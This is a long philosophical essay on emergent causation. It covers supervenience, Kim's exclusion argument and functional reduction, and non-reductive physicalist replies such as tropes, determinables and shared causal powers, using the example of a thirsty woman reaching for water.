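# Emergent causation and higher-level laws: whether higher-level states have causal powers beyond microphysics

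## Levels, dependence and causal power: the terms of the question

Emergent causation is causation by states of whole systems, such as thirst in a person or temperature in a gas, where those states have some causal power of their own even though the systems consist entirely of physical parts. Temperature and thirst are higher-level properties because they belong to a whole system and not to its smallest parts. An electron, for example, has charge and mass but no temperature or thirst. Every science above physics states laws about higher-level properties. Philosophers disagree about whether these properties cause anything themselves or whether causes among the smallest parts produce every effect.

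A woman who has walked for an hour in the sun is thirsty (T). Her brain is in a particular neural state, N1, which makes her thirsty. A different neural state, N2 or N3, might make another person thirsty, or the same woman next week. The woman reaches for a glass of water (R). What caused R?

"Her thirst" and "N1" each look like a full answer. If she had not been thirsty, she would have left the glass where it was, and anyone who knows that she is thirsty can predict the movement without knowing anything about neurons. A physiologist could trace the electrical activity from N1 through the motor cortex and down the nerves of the arm to the contracting muscle fibres without mentioning thirst. If either answer is complete, it is hard to see what the other adds.

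### Supervenience and realization

Thirst depends on the state of the brain and body, and the usual way to make that dependence precise is the notion of supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when nothing can differ in the first without differing in the second. Two people who match in every physical respect, down to the last molecule, must then match in whether they are thirsty. The notion has several versions. The strong one, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim formulated in 1984, appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) in this form, with A for the higher-level properties, B for the lower-level ones and the box for "necessarily":

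$$\Box\,\forall x\,\forall F\in A\,\big[Fx \rightarrow \exists G\in B\,(Gx \wedge \Box\,\forall y\,(Gy \rightarrow Fy))\big]$$

In words, the thesis is that, necessarily, anything with a higher-level property F also has some lower-level property G such that, necessarily, whatever has G has F. If F is thirst and G is N1, then the woman is thirsty, she is in N1, and nobody could be in N1 without being thirsty. For this to be true, N1 has to include enough of the surrounding brain and body, since the same firing pattern in a dish of cells would not be anybody's thirst. The converse fails, since people can be thirsty without being in N1. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, points out that most people who state such theses intend this asymmetry, although supervenience itself does not include it.

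The strength of the supervenience claim depends on the inner "necessarily". It may express metaphysical necessity, so that N1 could not occur without thirst even under different laws of nature, or nomological necessity, which holds only given the actual laws. Hardly anyone denies the weaker, nomological version. Even a dualist, for whom mind and body are different things, can accept that N1 brings thirst with it as a matter of natural law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Saul Kripke's image of God fixing the physical facts. If the supervenience is metaphysical, she then has nothing left to do, but if it is merely nomological, she must also lay down a law that connects N1 with thirst.

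Supervenience is only a pattern of covariation. Bennett's example is that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt today. The sum cannot vary, so it cannot vary without a difference in whether she is wearing one, even though the T-shirt has nothing to do with the sum.

Realization is the more informative notion. A lower-level state realizes a higher-level one when it makes the higher-level state present on a given occasion. On a common account, the higher-level state is a causal role, and the realizer is whatever fills that role. Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, uses pain as his example. If being in pain is being in a state that tissue damage typically causes and that typically causes aversive behaviour, neuroscience can look for the state that fits. Thirst would likewise be the state that loss of water typically causes and that typically causes drinking. N1 fills this role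 in this woman, N2 or N3 fills it in other people, and perhaps something quite different fills it in an octopus. Philosophers use the term multiple realization for the fact that one higher-level property can have different realizers.

It also requires a distinction between types and tokens. Thirst, which millions of people share, is a type, and this woman's thirst this afternoon is a token of it. If people can be thirsty without N1, the type thirst is not the type N1, but this token of thirst might still be the same event as this token of N1. That seems to solve the puzzle quickly, because one event under two names is only one cause.

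But the puzzle returns for properties. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives the example of a square paperweight dropped into soft clay. The paperweight's shape accounts for the outline of the dent and its mass for the depth, while its colour contributes nothing. Likewise, even if T and N1 are a single event, one can still ask whether the arm moved because that event was a thirst or because it was an N1.

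### Directions of causation, and two ways for it to go wrong

When loss of water from the blood makes the woman thirsty, a lower-level event causes a higher-level state, which is upward causation. Her thirst may then make her think of the glass on the table, which is causation within the same level. If the thirst also makes ions cross the membranes of nerve cells in her arm, a higher-level state causes a lower-level event, which is downward causation. Realization differs from all three because being in N1 makes her thirsty at that same moment, rather than producing the thirst a moment later.

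If T and N1 are distinct and each is sufficient for R, then R may seem to have more causes than it needs. An effect is overdetermined when it has two or more distinct causes, each sufficient by itself. Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, imagines a bullet and a bolt of lightning hitting a man at the same instant, when either would have killed him. One can test for overdetermination by imagining each cause absent and seeing whether the effect still follows. The bullet would still kill the man without the lightning. But thirst without its realizer, or N1 without thirst, is much stranger to imagine, and if the supervenience is metaphysical, N1 without thirst is impossible. Whether "overdetermined" is the right word for R is therefore part of the dispute.

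The opposite danger is that N1 does all the causing, which would make the thirst an epiphenomenon, something that has causes but no effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* compares an epiphenomenon to a shadow, but the comparison is inexact because shadows do have effects, such as darkening the ground and sometimes frightening people. An epiphenomenal thirst would not make the woman reach for water or even think of it.

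### Causal closure

N1 owes its apparent advantage to a general thesis, the causal closure of the physical, which says that every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient purely physical cause. Other domains are not closed in this way. Papineau's examples are biology, since a meteorite impact triggered the extinction of the dinosaurs, and meteorology, since burning carbon fuels warms the climate. For physical effects, including the contractions in the woman's arm, it does seem possible to find a cause within physics.

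Papineau requires the physical cause to be sufficient, because if it needed non-physical help, physics would not be causally closed. He also requires it to be immediate. Without that requirement, the principle would allow non-physical causes, as Lowe shows in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*. Suppose that water loss causes a wholly non-physical thirst, which causes the reaching. The water loss is still a sufficient physical cause of the reaching, even though a non-physical state comes between them. The principle that no physical effect has a non-physical cause would rule out the dualist's view, but Lowe objects that it merely asserts what the dualist denies.

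"Physical" also has more than one meaning. One reading that Papineau considers is "neither mental nor biological". Closure then raises a problem for thoughts and living processes but not for the temperature of a gas, which counts as physical. If "physical" means "microscopic", closure raises a problem for temperature as well, just as it does for thirst.

Closure differs from determinism, the thesis that the laws and the state of the world at one time fix its state at every later time. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, some events have no sufficient cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) therefore includes a version of closure on which prior physical circumstances fix the probability of each physical event. A non-physical thirst that made R more likely would violate this version. A world could also be deterministic without being closed. As Papineau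 recounts, nineteenth-century scientists could accept the conservation of energy and still believe in special mental forces, provided that those forces obeyed strict laws and returned any energy they took.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, separate determinism from closure even more sharply. The equation f = ma does not mark force as the cause and acceleration as the effect. That asymmetry comes in when someone asks which quantity they could manipulate to change the other. On their view, the vocabulary of physics can express determinism but not closure. The argument depends on tying causation to manipulation, which not all philosophers accept.

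Closure is also different from the claim that everything consists of physical parts. Leibniz accepted closure but denied that minds are physical, and he concluded that minds do not act on bodies at all. The British emergentists of the early twentieth century held that everything consists of matter, but that matter in certain arrangements has new powers and closure therefore fails.

### Useful descriptions, causes and new powers

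Someone who insists that thirst is "real", or that a whole is more than its parts, may mean no more than that higher-level descriptions are useful. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, give a condition for this. Let a be a complete microscopic state and $E_\alpha$ the rule that carries it forward in time. Let Φ be a map that groups many microscopic states into one summary state, and $E_\beta$ a rule that applies to summary states alone. The higher-level description works if

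$$\Phi(E_\alpha(a)) = E_\beta(\Phi(a))$$

at least approximately, and within some range of conditions. One could compute the motion of every particle in the woman and the room for three seconds and then describe the result in ordinary words. Or one could begin with "thirsty, glass within reach" and apply the everyday rule that thirsty people drink. If both routes end at "reaching for the glass", the everyday rule is a good one. Carroll and Parola stress that nobody should take such agreement for granted, because throwing away most of the information about a system generally ruins prediction.

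Still, none of this makes thirst a cause. A thermometer reading helps predict whether a pond will freeze, but it doesn't cause the freezing. The claim that higher-level states are causes means that R happened because of the thirst, not just that R could be predicted from it. A bolder claim is that higher-level states add powers that physics lacks, so that particles in the woman's arm move in ways that physical forces alone would not move them. One can accept that thirst is a cause and reject this bolder claim, because the thirst might cause R through powers that it owes entirely to N1.

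Weak and strong emergence differ over closure. Weakly emergent properties are distinct from their physical basis and causally effective, but they add no fundamental powers, so they are consistent with closure. Strongly emergent properties bring fundamentally new powers or laws, so they violate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* makes this distinction and adds that weak emergentists typically take the basis to necessitate the higher-level property metaphysically, while strong emergentists take it to do so only nomologically. Someone who grants only that talk of thirst is useful has not yet accepted either view.

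Carroll and Parola's nearest equivalent to strong emergence is looser than this, because it allows a single microscopic state to go with several higher-level states. Most strong emergentists would not want to allow that. Kim notes that the classic ones expected the same neural configuration to give rise to the same mental state every time.

Writers use the terms "weak" and "strong" emergence inconsistently. According to *What is emergence, after all?* (2025), scientists who speak of emergence almost always mean the weak kind, while *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, includes the complaint that the two terms have no agreed definitions and carry too many associations to be useful. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, uses "weak emergence" for a narrower notion from the study of complex systems. Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls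 a phenomenon strongly emergent when one cannot deduce truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent when those truths are merely unexpected. On this definition, a strongly emergent thirst could be an epiphenomenon, with no causal powers.

Deducibility in principle is easy to confuse with predictability in practice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* explains that a system of many parts may obey strict deterministic laws and still be unpredictable, because tiny differences in its starting state have consequences that nobody can foresee. Limits on measurement and computing prevent the forecast. A phenomenon is underivable in principle only if someone with complete knowledge of the lower level and unlimited time to calculate still could not deduce it.

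Kim notes that a neuroscientist who had often seen N1 and thirst together could predict thirst from N1 with great confidence. But her prediction would use the correlation as a premise, and the emergentists' claim was about what follows from the neural facts alone. So N1 might determine thirst, and experience might let her predict it every time, even if thirst could not be derived from those facts.

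### What hangs on the answer

A wink, unlike a blink, has an intention among its causes. If intentions never caused bodily movements, nobody would ever have winked or performed any other action for which people praise or blame one another. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) argues that a person whose deliberations and decisions had no effect on behaviour would be hardly more than a passive observer of their own body, and that it would make little sense to resent or be grateful for what that body did.

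The answer also affects the standing of sciences other than physics. Economists explain movements in financial markets by what traders believe about next month's oil price, and biologists explain the repair of a cell without mentioning quarks. If higher-level states are causes, such explanations identify what brought the outcome about. If these states are only useful summaries, the explanations are like a thermometer reading, reliable for prediction but no guide to what caused the outcome. If some of these states are strongly emergent, physics does not fully account for how matter moves, at least inside certain organisms.

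The question may matter even more for minds, because some philosophers hold that to exist is to have causal powers, and by that standard a thirst that caused nothing would hardly count as existing. Even without that standard, the answer determines whether a decision to drink can move an arm and, if it can, whether it ever moves the arm in a way that the physics of the brain would not have moved it anyway.

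## The exclusion argument and the reductive view

Jaegwon Kim argued for more than two decades that if thirst is distinct from its neural basis, it cannot cause an arm to move. He was arguing against non-reductive physicalism, the view that everything is physically constituted but higher-level properties are not identical with physical ones. Kim thought that defenders of this view would have to either identify thirst with something physical or accept that it has no effects. His argument, known as the exclusion argument or the supervenience argument, has two stages.

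### Stage one: causing a decision by way of the brain

Suppose that the woman's thirst (T) causes her decision to drink (D), which also has a neural basis (B). Given B, she has made the decision, whatever happened beforehand. So her thirst and her brain state both seem to explain why D occurred. Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, holds that these explanations compete, and that the only account that accommodates both is that the thirst caused the decision by causing B.

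Kim's examples make this look like common sense. A sculptor makes a block of marble beautiful by giving it the right shape and texture, because no one can work on the beauty directly. A bee sting causes pain by causing the neural condition from which pain arises. Kim generalizes that to cause any property above the lowest level, one must cause the conditions on which it depends. If that is right, T can cause D only by causing B. Since B is a brain state, causation from one mental state to another requires downward causation.

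Kim thinks downward causation is coherent when a whole affects its parts at a later time. When someone walks to the kitchen for a drink, for example, all of that person's organs are in the kitchen ten seconds later. Kim also accepts the neurophysiologist Roger Sperry's image of a rolling wheel that carries its own molecules along, provided the wheel's motion at one moment affects the molecules at a later one. A thirst that changes the brain a moment later is coherent for the same reason. Kim objects only to a whole that causes, at a single instant, the arrangement of parts on which it depends at that instant. A part would need to have its property already, in order to help produce the whole, and also not have it yet, because the whole was still bringing it about.

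### Stage two: one cause too many

The woman's reaching (R) is a bodily movement and therefore a physical event, so the second stage can start from it directly:

1. T causes R. (This is the assumption under test.)
2. R has a sufficient physical cause at the time of T, namely N1. (Causal closure, with physiology identifying the cause.)
3. T is not identical with N1. (Irreducibility.)
4. T and N1 do not overdetermine R.
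5. No event has more than one sufficient cause at a time unless it is genuinely overdetermined. (The exclusion principle.)
6. Therefore T does not cause R.

Step 6 contradicts step 1. If B replaces R, the same steps show that T does not cause B. It then follows from stage one that T does not cause the decision either.

The argument uses supervenience in stage one to give the decision a physical basis. Closure implies that R has a physical cause, irreducibility implies that this cause is distinct from the thirst, and the exclusion principle rules out both being causes of R. Kim often appeals to closure a second time to determine which one to reject. If we rejected N1 and kept the thirst, closure would require some other physical cause of R, which would compete with the thirst in the same way.

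For step 4, Kim relies on the ordinary idea of overdetermination, in which independent causal chains meet at one effect, as with the bullet and the lightning. N1 and T are not independent in that way, because N1 guarantees T. Kim also finds it incredible that every action performed out of thirst should have two sufficient causes, though some non-reductive physicalists reply that this doubling is harmless.

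The exclusion principle began as a claim about explanation. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes a 1989 formulation on which a full causal explanation of an event appears to exclude any independent one. The later version concerns causes, and it includes the words "at a time" so that it does not apply to causal chains. Throwing a brick and the brick's striking the window can both be sufficient causes of the breakage, because the throw leads to the impact. Kim supports the principle with a metaphor of work, asking what is left for the thirst to do if N1 is enough to move the arm. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, replies that if causal laws at several levels each specify sufficient causes, two sufficient causes need not amount to twice the work required.

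In another version, Kim replaces step 2 with the argument that N1 is sufficient for T, and T is by assumption sufficient for R, so N1 is sufficient for R and qualifies as its cause. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, point out that this version does not need closure, even where Kim cites it, because the contradiction already follows without it.

They also find a hidden premise in both versions. Irreducibility says that the property of being thirsty is not the property of being in N1, whereas causes are particular events. All that follows, if this afternoon's thirst caused R, is that this thirst and this occurrence of N1 are one event. To get Kim's conclusion one must add his own criterion for when events are identical. Writing [x, P, t] for the event of x's having property P at time t, the criterion is

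$$[x,P,t]=[y,Q,t'] \iff x=y,\ P=Q \text{ and } t=t'$$

Under this criterion, different properties always make different events. But Donald Davidson and Jerry Fodor, who founded non-reductive physicalism, held that each mental event is a physical event even though mental properties are not physical properties. The criterion therefore rules out their position before the argument starts.

Kim responds by asking in virtue of which property the event caused R, its being a thirst or its being an N1. This is a fair question, and the same one that arose about the paperweight's shape and colour. But it requires a different exclusion principle, because the one in step 5 concerns events rather than properties. Weslake (2024) states a suitable principle in *Exclusion Excluded*: once one set of properties fully explains what caused an event, no other properties can causally explain it. This version looks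 much less like a truism.

### Functional reduction

Kim avoids the conclusion by giving up step 3. If the woman's thirst is identical to her being in N1, R has only one cause and there is nothing to exclude. Kim proposes to establish this identity through a procedure he calls functional reduction. One first defines the higher-level property by its causal role, which is a conceptual task, and then finds the state that fills that role, which is a scientific one.

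Kim's model case is the gene. To be a gene is to be whatever transmits characteristics from parents to offspring. Biologists found that DNA does this, and molecular biology explains how. (In 1999 Kim counted the explanation as a third step.) Thirst would be reduced in the same way, with N1 as the state that fills its role in this woman.

The older model of reduction, which the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel developed, relies on bridge laws, laws that connect higher-level properties with lower-level ones. *Emergence* contrasts the two models by deriving the same conclusion in each way. With a bridge law, the derivation runs:

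1. Jones's C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre) are active at t.
2. Anyone whose C-fibres are active is in pain.
3. Therefore Jones is in pain at t.

The conclusion follows, but the second line already links pain to neural activity, like the correlation that let a neuroscientist predict thirst from N1. The British emergentists wanted to know why such correlations hold, for example why this neural activity goes with pain and not with an itch. Kim adds that even an epiphenomenalist can accept bridge laws, so a reduction that assumes them settles little about the relation between mind and brain.

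The functional derivation uses a neural state Q, which fills the role of pain in a certain population:

1. System s is in state Q at t.
2. In s and systems like it, tissue damage causes Q, and Q causes aversive behaviour.
3. By definition, a system is in pain if and only if it is in some state that tissue damage causes and that causes aversive behaviour.
4. Therefore s is in pain at t.

The first two lines mention only nerves, injuries and behaviour. They show that s is in the kind of state the definition describes, and the conclusion follows. The third line mentions pain, but Kim does not count it as an extra premise, because it gives the meaning of the word and reports no fact about pains. This derivation also contains a law, in the second line, which belongs wholly to the lower level. No one has to deduce pain from a description of neurons alone, because the definition ties pain to behaviour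 and research then ties the behaviour to the brain.

The derivation depends on its third line, which defines pain by its causal role. If being in pain involves more than filling that role, the derivation proves only that s is in a state with the causes and effects of pain. Kim himself doubts that any such definition captures how pain feels.

Where a functional definition is available, Kim applies his causal inheritance principle. If a system has a functional property on some occasion because it has a certain realizer, that instance of the property has exactly the causal powers of that instance of the realizer. This thirst can do whatever this N1 can do, and nothing else. Since no effect could ever reveal a difference between them, Kim sees nothing to gain by counting them as two and concludes that they are one. On this view, the thirst did make the woman reach for the glass, because the thirst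 was the neural state that made her reach.

That leaves thirst in general, which N2 realizes in someone else. One could identify it with the disjunctive property of being in N1 or N2 or any other realizer. This identity would hold only under the actual laws of nature, since other states would fill the role under different laws. Alternatively, one could say that there is no such property, only a concept that picks out different neural properties in different creatures. Kim thinks that thirst in general does not survive as a scientific property, because he holds that properties with very diverse realizers cannot figure in laws. The particular thirst still has its causal power, but as a neural event. Kim remarks that a property that reduces to a lower level belongs to that level. He suggests that we might keep "higher" and "lower" for descriptions, so that someone who says "she reached because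 she was thirsty" describes a neural cause in everyday terms.

### Do causal powers drain away?

The six steps apply equally to states that aren't mental. N1 is a state of neurons, which depends on biochemical states, which depend on the states of atoms, and so on down. If N1 excludes thirst as a cause, then N1's biochemical basis should exclude N1. Block cites this as a reason to reject the exclusion principle. The principle would imply that nothing above fundamental physics causes anything, which is already hard to believe. And if there is no fundamental level, because matter divides without end and has new properties at every stage, then each level loses its causal powers to the one below it, and there is no causation at all.

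Block's argument requires only that physicists have not ruled out endlessly divisible matter. He imagines a lawyer for a tobacco company who argues that, since physics may have no bottom level, it is an open question whether cancer ever causes death, and that the company therefore owes no damages. No court should accept this. The argument has gone wrong somewhere, because it makes the settled fact that some things cause others depend on the open question of whether there is a bottom level. Someone might object that the world could also have begun five seconds ago, yet nobody lets that possibility cast doubt on medicine. Block replies that the five-second world is a sceptic's fantasy, whereas endless divisibility is a hypothesis about matter that educated people reputedly once took for granted without doubting that diseases kill.

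Kim had already replied in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), which Block quotes at length, to an earlier statement of the objection. He distinguishes levels from orders. Larger things are on higher levels, so a person is above her cells, and her cells are above her molecules. Orders rank the properties of a single thing. Socrates' goodness depends on his honesty and courage, but all three are properties of Socrates. Likewise, thirst and N1 are both properties of the woman, so when N1 displaces thirst as a cause, the causal power stays with her and does not pass to her molecules.

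Large things can also have powers that their parts lack. Kim had a vase on his desk with a mass of 1 kg. If it fell from the window of his second-floor office, it would push air molecules aside on the way down and scatter molecules when it hit the pavement. No proper part of the vase, whether a molecule or something larger, has a mass of 1 kg, so none has the powers that go with that mass.

Block grants that this stops causal power from draining out of people and into particles, but it does not stop power from draining from one property of a person to another. The woman has biochemical properties, atomic properties and perhaps properties at the scale of elementary particles. Kim concedes that these properties still compete, even though they all belong to her and so are at the same level.

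What does the work in Kim's reply is a further notion, that of a micro-based property. To have one is to consist of certain parts that have certain properties and stand in a certain relation:

$$P_1(a_1)\wedge\dots\wedge P_n(a_n)\wedge R^*(a_1,\dots,a_n)$$

Here the a's are the parts, the P's their properties and R* the relation among them. A micro-based property is identical with this configuration of parts, so the two do not compete as causes. If being water is being H₂O, then H₂O cannot exclude water as a cause. If N1 is likewise identical with a biochemical configuration, and that with an atomic one, its causal powers do not drain away to lower levels. This would hold even if the levels were endless, since each would have the same property under a different description.

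This reply is good wherever the identities hold, but Block's final objection is that they often fail. Diamond is a crystal and glass is an amorphous solid, yet both can be rigid, so rigidity cannot be identical with both structures. Rigidity also helps explain how a body moves, for instance why a bicycle turns when its rider leans. Temperature, similarly, seems to have one basis in a gas, another in a solid and another in a vacuum. Kim could split rigidity into two properties, one for each structure, but Block asks what justifies the split apart from the wish to save the exclusion principle. The same difficulty arises for the vase, because a bronze statue with a very different microscopic make-up can also have a mass of 1 kg.

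So the exclusion argument need not deny causal powers to every higher level, but higher-level properties keep those powers only if they are strictly identical to lower-level ones. Multiple realization threatens these identities in physics as much as in psychology. Kim allows in a note that readers may restrict his argument to consciousness and the other standard examples of emergence, but this restriction looks arbitrary without a reason to treat rigidity differently from thirst.

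### Corry on the meaning of "cause"

In Kim's argument, "cause" has to mean the same thing at every step. Corry (2013), in *Emerging from the Causal Drain*, argues that no single meaning works in the version without closure, which he calls the Direct Argument. That version needs three claims to be true together: N1 causes R, N1 does not cause T, and simultaneous sufficient causes exclude one another.

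Suppose first that a cause is anything sufficient for its effect under the laws of nature. N1 is sufficient for T, and T is sufficient for R, so N1 causes R, as Kim wants. But then N1 also causes T. The three form a chain, like the throw, the impact and the broken window, and Kim never meant links in a chain to exclude one another.

Requiring causes to come before their effects avoids the chain, since N1 and T are simultaneous, but the exclusion principle then fails. Corry gives an example from physics. In a Stern–Gerlach apparatus, an uneven magnetic field deflects particles according to their spin and splits a beam of spin-½ particles in two. The only particles with a rest mass of 0.511 MeV are electrons and positrons, and all of them have spin ½, apparently as a matter of law. Having that mass and having that spin are therefore each sufficient, at the same time, for the beam to split,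 yet nobody would call the splitting overdetermined. If the mass and the spin don't count as independent because a law ties them together, then the principle doesn't apply to N1 and thirst either, since a law ties those together too.

If causes are conditions without which the effect would not have occurred, exclusion fails more obviously, because an effect can have several such conditions. A match, for example, needs both striking and oxygen to light. R may not even depend on N1 in this sense, because without N1 the woman might have been in N2 and still reached for the glass.

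Kim says he means something stronger, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that a cause produces its effect. If production requires more than sufficiency and dependence, it may obey the exclusion principle, but then we cannot infer that N1 produces R merely because N1 guarantees T and T produces R.

I find no gap in this as a case against the Direct Argument, but it does not refute the six-step version, because closure provides a physical cause of R in any sense of "cause". Corry's objection to that version is narrower. An emergentist can say that thirst is physical, in the sense that it belongs to a wholly material system, and that it is the physical cause closure requires. To block this reply, Kim must take closure to mean that every physical event has a cause traceable to the properties of the individual objects of fundamental physics. Emergentists deny that, so the argument gives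 them no new reason to change their minds. Whether they are right is an empirical question. Non-reductive physicalists who reject emergentism generally accept the stronger closure thesis, so the six-step version remains a problem for them unless they can dispute the exclusion principle.

### Campbell on stage one

Stage one depends on a conflict between saying that T caused the decision D and saying that D's basis B determines it. Kim calls the general idea that such claims conflict Edwards' dictum, after the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, who believed that God creates the world anew at every instant. On that view, nothing in the world at one moment can be responsible for how things are at the next. Kim sees the same conflict in a lump of bronze. Its present microstructure makes it yellow, so whether it was yellow a moment ago seems irrelevant.

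Campbell (2015), in *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?*, denies that there is a conflict. In Edwards' theology, God and the previous state of the world are competing causes. B, by contrast, determines the decision at the same moment rather than causing it. Kim elsewhere treats causation and this kind of determination as different kinds of dependence, and there seems to be no reason why an event cannot stand in both relations.

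Kim could appeal to his principle that no event has two complete and independent explanations. Campbell replies that the two explanations of B are not independent. T depends on N1, and N1 causes B, so a single network of dependence connects the thirst with the basis of the decision. Both explanations can be correct without downward causation from T to B. Kim's broader principle rules out two independent sources of an event, whether or not they are causes. Campbell finds this principle unmotivated and adds that it too applies only to independent sources.

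If Campbell is right, causation within a level does not automatically require causation across levels, and Block's drain cannot start. This matters most for sciences whose causes and effects both lie at a higher level. It helps much less in the case of the woman and her glass, because her reaching is a physical event. The claim that thirst caused it is already a claim of downward causation, so stage two applies without stage one. Campbell accepts that his objection does not defend non-reductive physicalism. *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory* presents Edwards' dictum as an obstacle for philosophers who would keep mental causes autonomous from physical ones too, then argues that the dictum conflicts with basic principles about action.

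### What each position gives up

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the positions by the premise each rejects. Most non-reductive physicalists dispute the exclusion principle, or its application to a state and its own realizer, and keep the other premises. One group argues that thirst is the better candidate for the cause of R because R would have followed whichever neural state had realized the thirst. *Contrastive mental causation* argues that this reply may exclude N1 instead of the thirst, and so conflict with closure.

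| Position | What it gives up | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Reductive physicalism | Irreducibility: T is distinct from N1 | Thirst in general breaks up into different neural properties, and feelings may resist the reduction |
| Non-reductive physicalism | The exclusion principle, or its application to T and N1 | It must explain why two sufficient causes are not one too many |
| Strong emergentism | Closure | Physics does not fully account for some movements of matter, and there should be evidence of this |
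| Epiphenomenalism | The causal efficacy of T | Nobody ever reaches for a glass because of thirst |
| Substance dualism | Supervenience, and also closure if minds move bodies | Two physically identical people could differ in whether they are thirsty |
| Eliminativism | The reality of T | Strictly speaking, nobody is ever thirsty |

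## Non-reductive physicalism: higher-level properties that share physical powers

Non-reductive physicalists who dispute the exclusion principle point out that thirst and N1, unlike the bullet and the lightning, do not coincide by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to Gus and his foot when he steps on Lilian's toe. Both Gus and his foot cause her discomfort, but nobody thinks that either cause is redundant.

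Someone who holds that T and N1 are distinct but don't compete must explain how their relation prevents the competition, and calling them "closely related" isn't enough. Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, accepts this burden on behalf of her own side. She also argues that the burden remains even if causation is mere dependence, with no push or energy passing from cause to effect, so that T and N1 have no fixed quantity of work to divide between them. Any decent theory of causation has to allow that firing squads sometimes overdetermine a death, so the theory cannot, by itself, show that the woman's case is different. That depends on how the two causes are related, and there are three main proposals about this relation.

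### One event with two properties

Macdonald and Macdonald (2010), in *Emergence and Downward Causation*, hold that this thirst and this occurrence of N1 are a single event, although being thirsty and being in N1 are different properties. Kim's criterion of event identity seemed to rule that out. The Macdonalds keep the criterion but deny that every property a person has at a time constitutes its own event. The properties that constitute the event in the woman's brain are physical, and her thirst supervenes on them. "Her being thirsty at noon" picks out that event without specifying what constitutes it.

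They take colour as their model. A red patch needs nothing further to be coloured, so a single instance is an instance of both properties. If the same is true of thirst and N1, only one event causes the reaching, and there is no second cause for the exclusion principle to rule out. There is also no downward causation between instances, because only properties come in levels and "at the level of instances, the world is flat".

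Kim would agree that this thirst has exactly the powers of this N1. He goes on to infer that thirst has no causal powers of its own, and the Macdonalds reject that inference. What a property can do depends on all its instances, and some instances of thirst are instances of N2 or N3. Thirst and N1 therefore differ in their causal profiles even though they coincide in this woman this afternoon. (The Macdonalds call such properties strongly emergent, but they accept closure, so in the sense used here their view is a form of weak emergence.)

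The philosopher David Robb reaches a similar position by distinguishing two meanings of "property". A property may be a trope, which belongs to one object alone, such as the particular redness of one brick, or a type, which many objects can have in common. Robb holds that tropes are causes and that multiple realization concerns types. The woman's thirst trope is her N1 trope, and it falls under two types.

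Critics ask whether the trope moved her arm as a thirst or only as an N1, the same question that arose about the paperweight's shape and colour. A defender of tropes can answer that a trope already is a property, so it needs no further property in virtue of which it acts. The Macdonalds can't say this, because they take causes to be events. They treat the question as a separate problem about explanation. The identity is enough to show that her thirst caused the reaching, but not that the event's being a thirst explains why she reached.

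### Red and scarlet

In 1992 Stephen Yablo proposed that thirst stands to N1 as red stands to scarlet. Red is a determinable, a property that things can have in more specific ways, and scarlet is one of its determinates. *Determining the mental to physical relationship* recounts his example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things, who pecks at a scarlet patch. She pecks because the patch is red and also, in a sense, because it is scarlet. (Yablo went on to argue that one of these is the better cause.) If scarlet excluded red as a cause, a still more exact shade would exclude scarlet, and only perfectly specific properties would cause anything. On Yablo's view N1 is likewise a specific way of being thirsty, so it doesn't exclude thirst as a cause either.

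The relation between a determinable property, such as red, and a determinate of it, such as scarlet, is closer than that between a whole description and one of its parts. Wilson (2009), in *Determination, realization and mental causation*, contrasts it with the traditional definition of a human being as a rational animal, which adds rationality to animality. Nothing comparable can be added to red to make it scarlet.

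Many philosophers accept this account of colours but doubt that thirst is a determinable of N1. *Determination and mental causation* (1997) argues that the solution fails on two common accounts of the mental, token identity theories and dispositional theories. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) lists three conditions for determination that the mental and the physical don't meet. First, determinates of one determinable must be incompatible, so a patch can't be scarlet and crimson all over, but nothing obvious prevents a brain from being in two thirst-realizing states at once. Second, a determinate can't fall under unrelated determinables, but one neural state might realize both thirst and irritability. Third, a determinate and its determinables must form a single series of widening scope, as scarlet, red and coloured do, but N1 and thirst don't belong to any such series.

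The condition about unrelated determinables also bears on Kim's view. Wilson (2024), in *Author Meets Critics Session on Metaphysical Emergence*, discusses vitamin B12, which comes in four chemical forms that can perform the same function. A single structure can also play different roles, such as helping to make DNA and form blood cells. If one structure has three functions, a reductionist who identifies each function with a lower-level property must say which property each function is. The structure itself can't be all three, so its having several functions is a problem for strict identity as well as for determinables.

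Another doubt is that even the most specific thirst psychology can describe might have several neural realizers. If so, neural detail seems to be the wrong kind of detail to make a thirst more specific. Wilson answers objections like this with metamers, colours that look the same but are produced by different mixtures of wavelengths. Colour scientists treat metamers as specific kinds of colour, even though the eye can't tell them apart. So a property that counts as fully specific in one science can have more specific versions in another. This helps, but it doesn't remove the worry that one neural state may realize quite unrelated mental states.

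Menzies (2006), in *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation*, separates Yablo's claim that determinates don't exclude their determinables from his claim that the relation between mental and neural properties is determination, or at least analogous to it. If an analogy is enough, as it may be, several of the objections lose their force. But we then need to know which feature of red and scarlet keeps them from competing as causes, so that we can check whether thirst and N1 share it.

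### Three powers out of five

Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson suggest that the feature is an overlap of causal powers. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that N1 has just five:

| Power | N1 | Thirst | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make her reach for water within reach | yes | yes | yes |
| To turn her thoughts to water | yes | yes | yes |
| To make her say "yes" when someone asks if she is thirsty | yes | yes | yes |
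| To produce a signal in an electrode at site 1 in her brain | yes | no | no |
| To raise oxygen use in the cells around site 1 | yes | no | no |

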